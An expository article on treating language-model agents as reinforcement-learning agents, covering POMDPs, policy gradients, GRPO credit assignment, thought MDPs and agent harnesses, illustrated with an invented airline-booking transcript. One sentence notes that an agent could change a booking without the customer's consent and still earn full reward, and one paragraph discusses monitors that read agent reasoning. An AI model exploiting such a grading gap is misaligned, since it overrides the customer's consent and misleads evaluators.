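# Where the environment ends for a text-generating agent

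## Policies, environments and transcripts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the scores its behaviour earns. Researchers usually describe this in terms of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds by its own rules. For example, a chess program picks a move and the opponent replies, or a controller sets a voltage and a robot arm swings. Researchers now apply the same description to large language models, which are programs that read and write text. The line between agent and environment is harder to find in this case, because the agent's actions and the environment's responses both end up as text in a single transcript.

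A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Training does not distinguish between speakers, so a model trained on customer-service logs can continue the clerk's lines, the customer's lines and the booking system's printout in the same way.

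Developers turn such a model into an agent by placing it in a loop. Software gives the model the transcript so far, and the model writes either a message, which the software passes to a person, or a command, which the software runs. The software then adds the person's reply or the command's output to the transcript, and the model writes again.

### An airline assistant

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents such as assistants that change flight bookings. Its airline agent receives a rulebook and a set of tools that read or alter a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer. The rulebook forbids changes to basic economy flights and requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to the database. The conversation below is invented, but it uses the benchmark's tools and follows its rules.

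| Line | Produced by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | I have a flight to Denver on Friday and need to go on Saturday instead. My user ID is lena_ortiz_4410 and the reservation is K7Q2ZD. |
| 2 | Assistant | `get_reservation_details("K7Q2ZD")` |
| 3 | Database | One way, Seattle to Denver, 24 May, economy, one passenger, 131 dollars, Visa card |
| 4 | Assistant | `search_direct_flight("SEA", "DEN", "2024-05-25")` |
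| 5 | Database | One flight, departs 09:05, economy seats available at 169 dollars |
| 6 | Assistant | There is a 9:05 flight on Saturday for 38 dollars more. Shall I move you to it and charge the same Visa card? |
| 7 | Customer | Yes, please. |
| 8 | Assistant | `update_reservation_flights("K7Q2ZD", ...)` |

The even lines come from the agent and the odd lines from its environment, here a person and a piece of software together. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives a probability to each thing the agent might do next. In this example the policy is the language model, not a rulebook such as an airline's policy.

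### States, actions and what the agent can see

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives a number that measures how well the step went. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

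R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where τ is the trajectory, the full record of the run. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" refers to a condition on the state: it must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so that the dynamics need only the present state and action.

The airline assistant never sees such a state. The full state would include every row of the database and whatever the customer wants but has not yet mentioned. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment's state is hidden and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. The agent must choose each action based on the history, meaning everything in the transcript so far. Yao and colleagues set up their benchmark this way. Neither the agent nor the customer can look at the database directly. The customer's state consists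 of a written instruction plus the conversation, and the customer never sees lines 2 to 5 of the example.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes older language-model training as a very small MDP in which the only state was a prompt, the only action was a complete response, and the episode ended there. An agent that uses tools needs the full POMDP, with many steps and a state that changes between them. The paper also divides the agent's output into plain text, which it says leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which query or alter the environment. This division fails when the agent is talking to a customer. Line 6 is plain text, but it changes what the customer knows and leads to the "yes" in line 7. Below, each complete message or tool call counts as one action, although one can also treat every token as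 an action.

In τ-bench, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contained all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that this check is incomplete, because an agent that skipped line 6 and changed the booking without asking could still score 1.

### The probability of a transcript

Let xₜ stand for the text that the environment adds at turn t, aₜ for the agent's text that follows it, and hₜ₋₁ for everything before that turn. The probability of the whole transcript under policy π is then a product over turns:

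P^π(τ) = ∏ₜ P^π(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The example has four turns, so its probability has eight factors: the probability that a customer opens with line 1, that the assistant then looks up the reservation, that the lookup returns line 3, and so on. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) factor the probability of a conversation between a user and an agent this way, and the same form works equally well for tool outputs.

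There is one difference between their formula and the one above. They write the user's factor as P, without the superscript π, because they assume that the user's reply depends only on the history. That small change of notation is a substantive claim, and the dynamics are separable when it is true: for any two policies π and π′, and any history h that both can reach,

P^π(x | h) = P^π′(x | h).

Suppose that 80% of customers who have seen exactly the conversation in lines 1 to 6 say yes. Under separability, the figure is still 80% when a different assistant, one that rarely makes such offers, produces the same six lines. Assistants can still differ in how often they hear "yes" overall. A rude assistant will be refused more often because it produces ruder transcripts, which the formula already accounts for.

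In a POMDP, separability follows from the definitions. The joint probability of a transcript and the hidden states behind it is the product of the starting state's probability, the dynamics, the probabilities of the observations given the states, and the policy's probabilities. The policy's terms depend only on the transcript, so they are the same for all hidden states and cancel when one conditions on the transcript, and the resulting distribution over hidden states does not depend on π. This argument requires the hidden dynamics and the starting mix of customers and bookings to be the same under every policy, and it requires the agent to act only on the transcript. If a supervisor privately tells the assistant which callers matter, the assistant's choices depend on information about the caller that is not in the transcript, and the policy's terms no longer cancel.

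The same reasoning explains why even a perfectly predictable tool contributes an uncertain term to the product. The tools in τ-bench are Python functions, and the same call on the same database always gives the same result. But the agent does not have the database, so it can only guess line 5 from lines 1 to 4, while anyone who can read the flight table can predict it with certainty.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the dynamics and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. One of their motivating cases is a recommender system that changes how people use a platform. In a simple example of theirs, only the reward shifts, and there is one state with two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is small and positive. A learner that treats the current rewards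 as fixed will always move to b, and then receives ½ per step. It would do better to choose a with probability ¼, which gives an average of ½ + ε/8. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most reinforcement learning research ignores such effects.

### Three questions about the environment's factor

Three questions about P(x | h) are easily confused: whether one can write it down, whether one can estimate it from logs, and whether it stays fixed when the policy changes.

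The product above, with its superscript, is just the chain rule of probability, which holds for any text cut into alternating pieces. One could cut up a novel this way and call every second paragraph the environment. Being able to write the formula is therefore no evidence that an environment with its own rules produced part of the text.

Logs can be used to estimate the factor only if they cover the relevant histories. If the assistant that produced the logs never offered a travel voucher, the logs contain no customer replies to such an offer. A language model trained on them will still assign probabilities to those replies, because it assigns probabilities to any text, but the logs can't be used to check those probabilities.

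Logs from a single policy, however many there are, cannot show whether the factor stays fixed, because that requires comparing at least two policies. Even a randomised experiment can mislead. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful style presumably does better. Then a company deploys careful cars widely. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off, which lengthens the journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment had measured how drivers respond to careful actions, not how they respond to a careful policy. In the decision processes that Bell and colleagues define, the dynamics therefore depend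 on the policy as well as on the state and the action. An airline's customers could likewise learn an assistant's habits and open with a different line 1.

In τ-bench, the environment is separable from the agent by construction. The database is code, and the customer is simulated by one version of GPT-4 with a fixed instruction, so neither changes when a developer swaps in a new agent. This makes comparisons between agents fair, but it doesn't show how real customers would respond.

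Putting the customer in the environment is also a choice. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor that adds telephone support, treats the customer as a second player with their own tools and observations, since a caller may have to change settings on a phone while the agent changes settings in the company's system. We can still include the customer's behaviour in P(x | h) and recover the two-part product if that behaviour is fixed, but if both players learn, the dynamics the agent faces change as the customer learns.

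### Learning from rollouts, from people and from a model

A rollout is one complete run of a policy in an environment. The most direct way to train on rollouts is the policy gradient: run the policy, then adjust its parameters θ so that the agent's text becomes more probable in the runs that scored well. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in its Spinning Up course, derives the rule from the trajectory product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. With the history in place of the state, what is left is

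∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ) ]

where J is the expected return. The learner needs no formula for customers or databases, only samples of what they do. But the step that removes the environment's terms assumes separability. If customers answered the same words differently as θ changed, the gradient would have a further term that this formula leaves out. For a language model there is also a practical side to the deletion, since the customer's and the database's tokens sit in the same transcript as the agent's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, a training framework for agents, use a mask to keep them out of the policy's update.

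Raw returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does from that point. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, computes the baseline from several attempts at the same task. Suppose the assistant attempts the Denver request eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These weights replace R(τ) in the update. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no learning signal. Some of the difference between attempts comes from chance variation in the environment. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they made the agent's word choice as predictable as the settings allowed and let the simulated customer vary.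 The agent solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but the chance that eight runs of the same task all succeeded was below 25%.

Many tasks have no database to check against, so developers rely on human judgement. Usually, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r such that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Developers then train the policy on the reward model's scores, which are available for any number of new responses without further human work. The scores are limited by what the human raters can judge, and a rater who reads only lines 1, 6 and 7 of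 the example cannot tell whether the assistant changed the booking.

The methods so far are model-free, meaning they improve the policy from sampled runs without estimating the dynamics. A model-based method also learns an approximation of P, and uses it to look ahead before acting or to generate artificial rollouts for training. For a text-generating agent, this approximation is a network that predicts the environment's text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes a network that takes the transcript and the agent's latest action and predicts the next observation, such as what a terminal would print after a command. The Qwen Team distinguishes training an agent against this predictor from training it against a live terminal or search engine. Artificial rollouts can cover operations that would be irreversible in a real system, and they need no sandbox or virtual machine. Training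 on them also depends more on separability. A model-free learner collects fresh responses from the environment each time its policy changes, so a shift in customers' behaviour shows up in its data. A model-based learner may fit its approximation of P to transcripts that an old policy produced and then train a new policy against it, so the shift would be missing from the new policy's training data.

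## Tokens, turns and thoughts as actions

The formulas so far count each complete message or tool call as one action, although the model produces it one token at a time. Dividing the same transcript into larger or smaller actions doesn't change the text or its probability, but it does change the number of steps and how a learning method distributes credit among them. Four formulations are common.

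| Formulation | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | The prompt | The whole answer | None, because the episode ends |
| Token | The prompt and every token so far | The next token | The token joins the state, and at the end of a turn the environment's text joins it too |
| Turn | The history at the start of the turn | A complete message or tool call | The environment replies, and both texts join the history |
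| Chunk | The history at the start of the chunk | All text up to the next tool call or the end of the task | The tool runs, and its output joins the history |

The one-prompt, one-answer MDP of the previous section is usually called a contextual bandit. Researchers also apply it to long runs with many tool calls, by treating everything the agent wrote as a single action and giving the whole run one score. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, this way.

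The team prefers chunks for training ROME, an open-source agent that works largely in terminals and software repositories. They argue that single tokens are too small a unit, since most tokens have no effect outside the transcript, and that a whole run is too large, since it contains several rounds of decisions. For an agent that mostly runs commands, chunks and turns are nearly the same. In the airline conversation they differ at line 6, where the assistant asks the customer a question. Read literally, the definition would put lines 6 and 8 in the same action, even though the customer's "yes" comes between them. Fitting it to conversations requires an extra rule that a message to a person also ends a chunk.

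At the token level, almost nothing happens that one could call dynamics. As Cheng and colleagues write it, the next state is the old state with the new token appended, with probability 1. Take an agent that writes three turns of 200 tokens each. Of its 600 steps, 597 only append a token, and three hand the text over to the environment. Those three steps contain all the uncertainty in P(x | h), the environment's factor from the previous section. The token formulation splits only the policy's factor:

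π(a | h) = ∏ⱼ π(yⱼ | h, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the turn. Appending works the same way under every policy, so 99.5% of the transitions in this example are separable for a trivial reason. Whether the customer's replies are separable depends on the other three.

Cheng and colleagues allow an explicit rule to build the agent's next input from the stored record at the end of a turn, rather than always adding the reply to the old text. Building this input is one function of the harness, the software around the model. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems with three such rules. Keeping only the question and the most recent tool output and analysis worked better than appending everything or having a language model summarise the history.

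### When the token and turn descriptions agree

A token-level and a turn-level description of the same task can agree on how good each policy is. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) shows this by building a token-level MDP from a turn-level MDP with discount factor γ. Each turn is L tokens long, with blank tokens added to shorter turns. A token-level state combines the turn-level state with what the agent has written so far in the current turn. The rewards are the same and arrive at the end of each turn. The discount per token is γ^(1/L), so a full turn is discounted by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.95 and L = 200, the discount per token is about 0.9997.

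Zhou and colleagues call the two MDPs equivalent because, for every policy that writes token by token and every state s at the start of a turn,

V^π(s) = Ṽ^π(s)

where V and Ṽ are the expected returns in the turn-level and token-level MDPs. The equation is slightly loose. If the reward arrives with the last token of a turn, the tokens before it have already cost some discount, and the token-level values are smaller by a factor of γ^((L−1)/L). That factor is the same for every policy, so both descriptions still rank policies in the same order. The padding matters more. Without it, a 20-token message would lose less to discounting than a 200-token message, and in a task with positive rewards the agent would have a reason to be brief that the turn-level description does not contain.

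This equivalence covers only values at the start of turns, because a half-written message has a value at the token level but no counterpart at the turn level. It also does not imply that the two versions are equally easy to learn. Many methods train a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from a given point, and use it to compute advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. A token-level critic has to pass information about the reward back through every token, and errors accumulate as it does. Zhou and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error in the advantages, and the token-level bound is larger by a factor of γ√L. For γ = 0.95 and L = 64, that is about 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the gap in practice could be much smaller. Both versions need the same data coverage, because a set of logs contains the same trajectories whether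 they are divided into tokens or turns.

ArCHer trains at both the turn level and the token level. A turn-level critic learns from all stored interactions, including those of older versions of the policy. Within each turn, a policy gradient trains the model token by token, with the critic's estimate as the reward at the end of the turn. Only the critic needs data from the environment. The token-level update does not use a reply to the model's message, because the critic's estimate replaces everything that would have followed.

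In one test, Twenty Questions, the agent must identify a hidden word. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, ArCHer, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a token-level policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This difference can't be attributed solely to using turns instead of tokens, because ArCHer also reuses its data, while PPO discards its data after each round. The researchers also tried deep Q-learning, a token-level method that reuses data, but could not get it to solve any of the tasks. That is weak evidence against token-level methods, because the implementation may have been at fault.

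### Discounting and credit

A discount factor can shrink rewards much more when applied per token than per turn. At 0.99 per token, a reward keeps about 13% of its weight after 200 tokens and 0.2% after 600. At 0.99 per turn, the first of three turns receives 98% of the final reward. Token-level methods can avoid this shrinkage by setting the discount factor to 1, but then a useless tool call at the start of a successful run gets as much credit as the call that completed the task.

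ROME's training applies the discount per chunk. Chunk k receives the weight

G_k = γ^Δ · R

where R is the final reward and Δ is the number of chunks from chunk k to the end. All the tokens in a chunk share this weight. If we treat each of the assistant's four lines in the Denver conversation as a chunk and set γ to 0.9, their weights in a successful run are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. *Let It Flow* argues that this suppresses failed early attempts, such as invalid tool calls, while keeping a strong signal near the solution.

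However, distance from the end is a poor measure of importance. If the assistant looked up the wrong reservation in line 2, nothing after it would help. The ROME team found that a small number of "crucial forks" decide most long tasks, and a fork can come early. They look for these forks by replaying a successful run up to some chunk and letting the current policy continue from there. If the policy succeeds much more often when the replay includes a certain chunk than when it stops just before it, that chunk was decisive. This measures credit more directly than discounting does, but it requires an environment that can be returned to an earlier point. Replaying the commands usually achieves this in a sandbox, but a conversation with a real customer can't be returned to line 5.

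Group baselines cause a different error. GRPO's baseline is the average score from the start of the task, even for actions that come late in a run. Suppose the assistant succeeds 25% of the time overall, but 90% of the time once the customer has said yes in line 7. From that point, a success is only 0.10 better than expected, but GRPO credits line 8 with 0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference, here 0.65, a structural bias. It equals the expected return at the current point minus the expected return at the start, so it is zero in a bandit, where the only decision comes at the start. In the plain policy gradient without discounting, the bias averages out because it does not depend on which action the agent chose. *SeeUPO* shows that it does not generally average out in the clipped updates that GRPO takes from PPO.

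The unit of action also matters when developers reuse data from an older policy. Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch between the older and current policies by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. If the current policy makes every token in a 200-token chunk 1% less likely, the whole chunk is 0.13 times as likely, which is its correct weight as a single action. ROME's training instead uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 0.99. This avoids extreme weights but corrects for much less of the mismatch.

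### Evidence for larger units

One reason to keep turn-level records is bookkeeping. Many frameworks store a conversation as text and convert it back to tokens for training, but the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model might write the reservation code K7Q2ZD as "K7", "Q2" and "ZD", and the conversion might return "K", "7Q2" and "ZD". Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens that the agent never chose. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by storing the exact tokens of each step along with its boundaries. Their method repeats computation, because each step becomes a separate training sample that begins with everything before it. In the example with three turns of 200 tokens, the model processes 1,200 tokens (200 + 400 + 600) instead of 600, excluding prompts and tool outputs.

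With Cheng and colleagues' step-level framework, reinforcement learning raised an untrained agent's success rate on a simulated shopping site from 23.8% to between 41.8% and 46.0%, depending on the algorithm. This shows that the framework can be used to train agents, but Cheng and colleagues do not compare it with a token-level one. Every algorithm in their comparison used the same step-level records. Developers can still assign credit to individual tokens within the framework.

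*Let It Flow* compares chunk-level training with the team's baseline on a small subset of ROME's training tasks. Chunk-level training produced steadier gradients and higher success rates on both training and validation tasks. The team changed the discounting, the importance weights and the masking of unreliable data together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Hu and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. Their method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as a separate player on a team that shares one final reward. After collecting a batch of runs, it updates the turns in reverse order, so each turn adapts to later turns that have already improved. This is similar to solving a game by working backwards from its final move. Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, two benchmarks in which agents call software tools over several turns.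 The table gives average scores across both for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| PPO, token level | 39.4% |
| GRPO, token level | 42.4% |
| GSPO, sequence level | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO, last turn first | 60.8% |
| SeeUPO, first turn first | 55.2% |
| SeeUPO, random order | 42.3% |
| SeeUPO, last turn first, no normalisation | 47.1% |
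| SeeUPO, last turn first, normalised within groups | 60.3% |

Most of this gain seems to depend on updating the turns in a sensible order. A larger unit alone does not explain it. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, works with whole sequences and did no better than the token-level methods. SeeUPO with a random update order uses the same turns as the full method but only matches GRPO. The full method takes about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO.

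Hu and colleagues also prove that updating from the last turn to the first converges to an optimal policy, but the proof does not explain the scores either. Normalising within groups breaks the guarantee and lowers the score by half a point, while omitting normalisation preserves the guarantee but lowers the score by almost 14 points. The theory also requires a separate policy for each turn, while the experiments use one network for all of them. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a large network can behave differently enough from turn to turn.

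Their notation also has no symbol for what the environment returns, such as tool outputs. Each turn's policy depends only on the initial task and the agent's earlier actions. This omission loses no information if the tools are deterministic and the initial state includes their databases, because the initial state and earlier actions then determine every output. But if a customer might answer either yes or no after the same actions, the formula would need to include the answer.

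### Reasoning as a kind of action

Language-model agents now commonly write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning usually never reaches the environment. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) train models by letting them play text games against themselves. They divide each response into reasoning and an executable move, and only the move enters the game. A turn-level MDP treats the reasoning as part of the action and does not model it separately.

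Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give reasoning its own place. Their thought MDP adds a set of thought states, a set of thought actions and a transition rule for thoughts to an ordinary MDP. The policy sees both the environment state s and the thought state m, and at each step it chooses one of two kinds of action:

- An environment action changes s according to the usual dynamics, earns a reward and leaves m as it was.
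- A thought action changes m to some m′, earns nothing and leaves s as it was.

Thought actions and environment actions each use up one step of discounting. For a language model answering a question, the environment state is the question plus the part of the output that counts as the answer, and the thought state is the rest of the output. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 enclosed its thinking between special markers, and the program that checked its answers ignored everything between them. Whether a token is a thought therefore depends on how other software treats it.

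Hanna and Corrado assume that thought transitions are deterministic, which appending text satisfies. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can reach a positive reward from every state. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks. If it thought for k steps and then acted, its return would be γᵏ times what it could get by taking the same action immediately.

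Thinking can still emerge during learning, because a policy in training is not yet optimal. Hanna and Corrado study policy iteration, an idealised procedure that alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching each state to the action that looks best. It switches to a thought that leads from m to m′ only if

γ · v_π(s, m′) > q_π(s, m, a) for every environment action a

where v_π is the expected return under the current policy, and q_π is the expected return from taking action a first. It follows that v_π(s, m′) > v_π(s, m), which is their main theorem. The policy must already do better in the new thought state than in the old one. For instance, if the best immediate action is worth 0.2, the new thought state is worth 0.7 and γ is 0.9, then thinking is worth 0.63 and the procedure selects it. Further thoughts follow as long as each one raises the value by more than the discount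 takes away.

Their example is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at one end. The initial policy walks away from the reward in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent first switches thought state and then walks to the reward. After four rounds it no longer switches when it is close, and after ten it walks straight to the reward from every position. An agent that learns from samples also has to try the thought to discover that it helps. Suppose the default behaviour reaches the goal 2% of the time, the alternative reaches it 50% of the time, and the agent picks the right thought with probability 10%. The agent then picks the right thought and reaches the goal about 5% of the time, which makes this route easier to discover than the default one.

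The claim that optimal policies never think also assumes an idealised policy that can store the right action for every state. A real network does a limited amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to produce some answers immediately. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-14B was right 0.9% of the time without any working and 95.2% of the time with working in the prompt. All 11 models improved. But the researchers had written correct partial sums into the prompt, so the models only had to add the last number. The experiment shows that a good thought state is valuable, as the theorem requires, but it doesn't show how often a model would reach such a state unaided.

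A second experiment did involve learning. The researchers trained a small network to walk to either of two corners of a grid, with a label for each corner appearing in its record of the episode. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. An agent that could output the labels as thoughts learned much faster than one that could not. After training, the agent with thoughts wrote the first label, walked to that corner, wrote the second label and walked to the other. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, whether or not they could output thoughts.

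How much a thought discounts later rewards depends on whether the time step is a token or a turn. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per token, a 200-token thought is worthwhile only if it multiplies the expected return by at least about 7.5. With one discount step per turn, a thought inside the turn adds no discounting. The same is true whenever γ is 1, and then the argument that an optimal policy never thinks no longer works.

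### Where the assumptions fail

In the thought MDP, the environment does not change while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado note that this assumption is reasonable for board games and text generation but not for driving, and suggest models in which the agent thinks and acts at the same time. An airline assistant falls between these cases, since the last economy seat on the 9:05 flight could sell while the assistant is reasoning about the fare rules. Two assistants might then write identical messages and get different results because one of them is slower. If the history contains only the messages, the environment's response appears to depend on the policy. Adding timestamps to the history would remove this source of dependence.

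Negative rewards are also common. The Twenty Questions task that Zhou and colleagues used gives −1 for every turn without a correct guess. In a thought MDP with these rewards, an agent that thought forever would score 0, the same score as guessing the word on the first try. Limits on the length of a turn prevent this in practice, but the thought MDP itself does not include them.

Thoughts can also earn rewards of their own. DeepSeek-R1's training, which motivated Hanna and Corrado's work, included a reward for opening and closing the thinking section properly. Feng and colleagues go much further. They have GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games, give the remaining games the average scores of their batch, and adjust the learning signal:

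A = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

Here A_game is the advantage based on winning or losing, φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the game. If φ = 0, the agent gets no credit for winning. After training with both φ and ψ, human raters scored how well the reasoning progressed at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.36 without ψ and 3.08 with training on game results alone. In this setup, a thought can be worth writing even if it does not lead to a better move.

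If a monitor can read the agent's thoughts and interrupt it, a thought can change what happens in the environment, which violates the other half of the definition. A model of an ordinary customer can leave the assistant's reasoning out of the history because the customer cannot see it, but a model of the monitor has to include it. If a developer removes the thoughts from the logs, two agents with the same visible messages may face different rates of interruption, and the environment will look inseparable from the policy even if the monitor applies one fixed rule to the full text.

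## The software between the model and the world

In line 8 of the airline conversation, the assistant writes `update_reservation_flights("K7Q2ZD", ...)`. This text can't change a booking until the harness recognises it as a tool call, reads the arguments and checks that the assistant may use the tool. Everything that passes between the model and the customer or the database goes through the harness.

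*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures: C builds the model's input from the stored state of the run, U executes the model's output and records what comes back, and T decides when to stop. Each step of the run is then

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

where c is the input, o is the observation, and s includes the harness's own records as well as the state of the environment. A stricter test comes from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*. To qualify, software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, actively manage its input, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a step limit. De Macedo's definition excludes evaluation harnesses, which run an agent on a benchmark and score it afterwards. The code that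 checks τ-bench's final database is an evaluation harness in this sense.

### On the way out and on the way back

A model's output only proposes an action. The harness may validate, reject or repair a proposed call before anything happens (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*). It may also ask a person for permission. A run can end because the harness cannot parse the output. One bug report collected for *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure, in which the LangChain framework stopped with an error after a model answered "Assistant, how can I help you today?"

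Harnesses also respond differently to the same mistake. Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a structured format. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI tries again when a call contains malformed JSON, while OpenCode, another general-purpose harness, has no such fallback.

When tool results return to the model, the main problem is their length. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a single test log can fill much of it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes Yuj, a coding harness that keeps the complete record but shows the model a shortened version. Once the input fills half the window, Yuj keeps the newest four tool results whole and cuts older ones down to their beginning and end. The permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles. In one run, the model saw 512 characters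 of a 26,684-character result.

Other harnesses remove old text less selectively. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models from the AI company MiniMax, describes a web-search harness that drops all earlier replies and tool outputs once a run has used 30% of the maximum context. Harnesses can also replace old text with a summary, or store notes outside the context window and reinsert them later.

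In all these cases, the model acts on C(h), the input the harness builds from the history h, not h itself. If two histories produce the same input, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next actions, no matter how different the situations are.

### Two places to draw the line

The harness must be counted as part of either the policy or the environment. The MiniMax report counts it, along with the tools, as part of the environment, and places the boundary at the model's generation interface, where text leaves the model. An action is one complete output, which may include reasoning, a tool call, a request to change the context, or a message to a sub-agent that takes on part of the task. The state is whatever the context window contains.

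This choice simplifies training. Each input and the output that followed it form one training sample, and training does not require knowing whether the harness appended a message or rewrote the whole history. MiniMax could therefore train its models inside hundreds of different harnesses, including some whose internal workings were hidden.

Most of the harness papers of 2026 treat the model and harness together as the agent. Zhang and colleagues write the agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and place repository files and application records outside it. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit version in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, for an agent that operates a phone. Their agent contains a function that turns the history into a prompt and a parser that turns the model's text into an action, so the text is not an action until it is parsed. They want memory to be part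 of the agent because they hope agents will eventually learn to manage it.

| | Line at the generation interface | Line at the tool interface |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model | The model and the harness |
| Action | One complete model output | One executed call or delivered message |
| Observation | The next input the harness builds | The tool's raw output or the customer's words |
| Replacing the model changes | The policy | The policy |
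| Replacing the harness changes | The dynamics | The policy |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the harness as separate from both the model and the environment, and uses a fourth term for the user or institution that delegates the task. This works well for describing a system, but anyone training one with reinforcement learning still has to specify which parts the algorithm adjusts.

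### A malformed call

Suppose a valid tool call completes the task with probability 0.8, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The harness repairs half of all malformed calls and discards the rest, which ends the run. At the generation interface, a malformed call is an action with a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It is not an action at the tool interface, where the only calls are those the harness executes, each with a value of 0.8.

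Both descriptions give the same expected return for the whole system. If 10% of the model's calls are malformed, the expected return at the generation interface is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. At the tool interface, the agent makes a call 95% of the time and does nothing 5% of the time, so the expected return is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The generation and tool interfaces give a learner different information. At the generation interface, valid calls score 0.4 higher than malformed ones, so training can discourage malformed text. MiniMax adds a direct penalty for format errors. At the tool interface, a repaired call looks exactly like one that was right the first time. Five of every 95 executed calls contain text the model did not write, so storing only executed calls would cause the same training error as converting stored text back to tokens.

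Where the boundary is drawn also determines which predictions stay valid when the harness changes. If a developer improves the harness so that it repairs 90% of malformed calls, the value of those calls at the generation interface rises to 0.72, but a dynamics model fitted to old logs will still predict 0.4. At the tool interface, the old figure of 0.8 still holds. A developer who expects to keep changing the harness therefore has a reason to model the tools separately. Modeling the harness and tools together is workable when many models will be trained inside one fixed harness, and it also captures what happens to malformed text.

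### Values that change when behaviour does not

Jiang (2019) analysed this problem in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, before language-model agents existed. The paper's example is a program that plays Atari games and shrinks each screen image before a neural network reads it. One can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal value function Q\*, which gives the best achievable expected return after each action in each state, generally differs.

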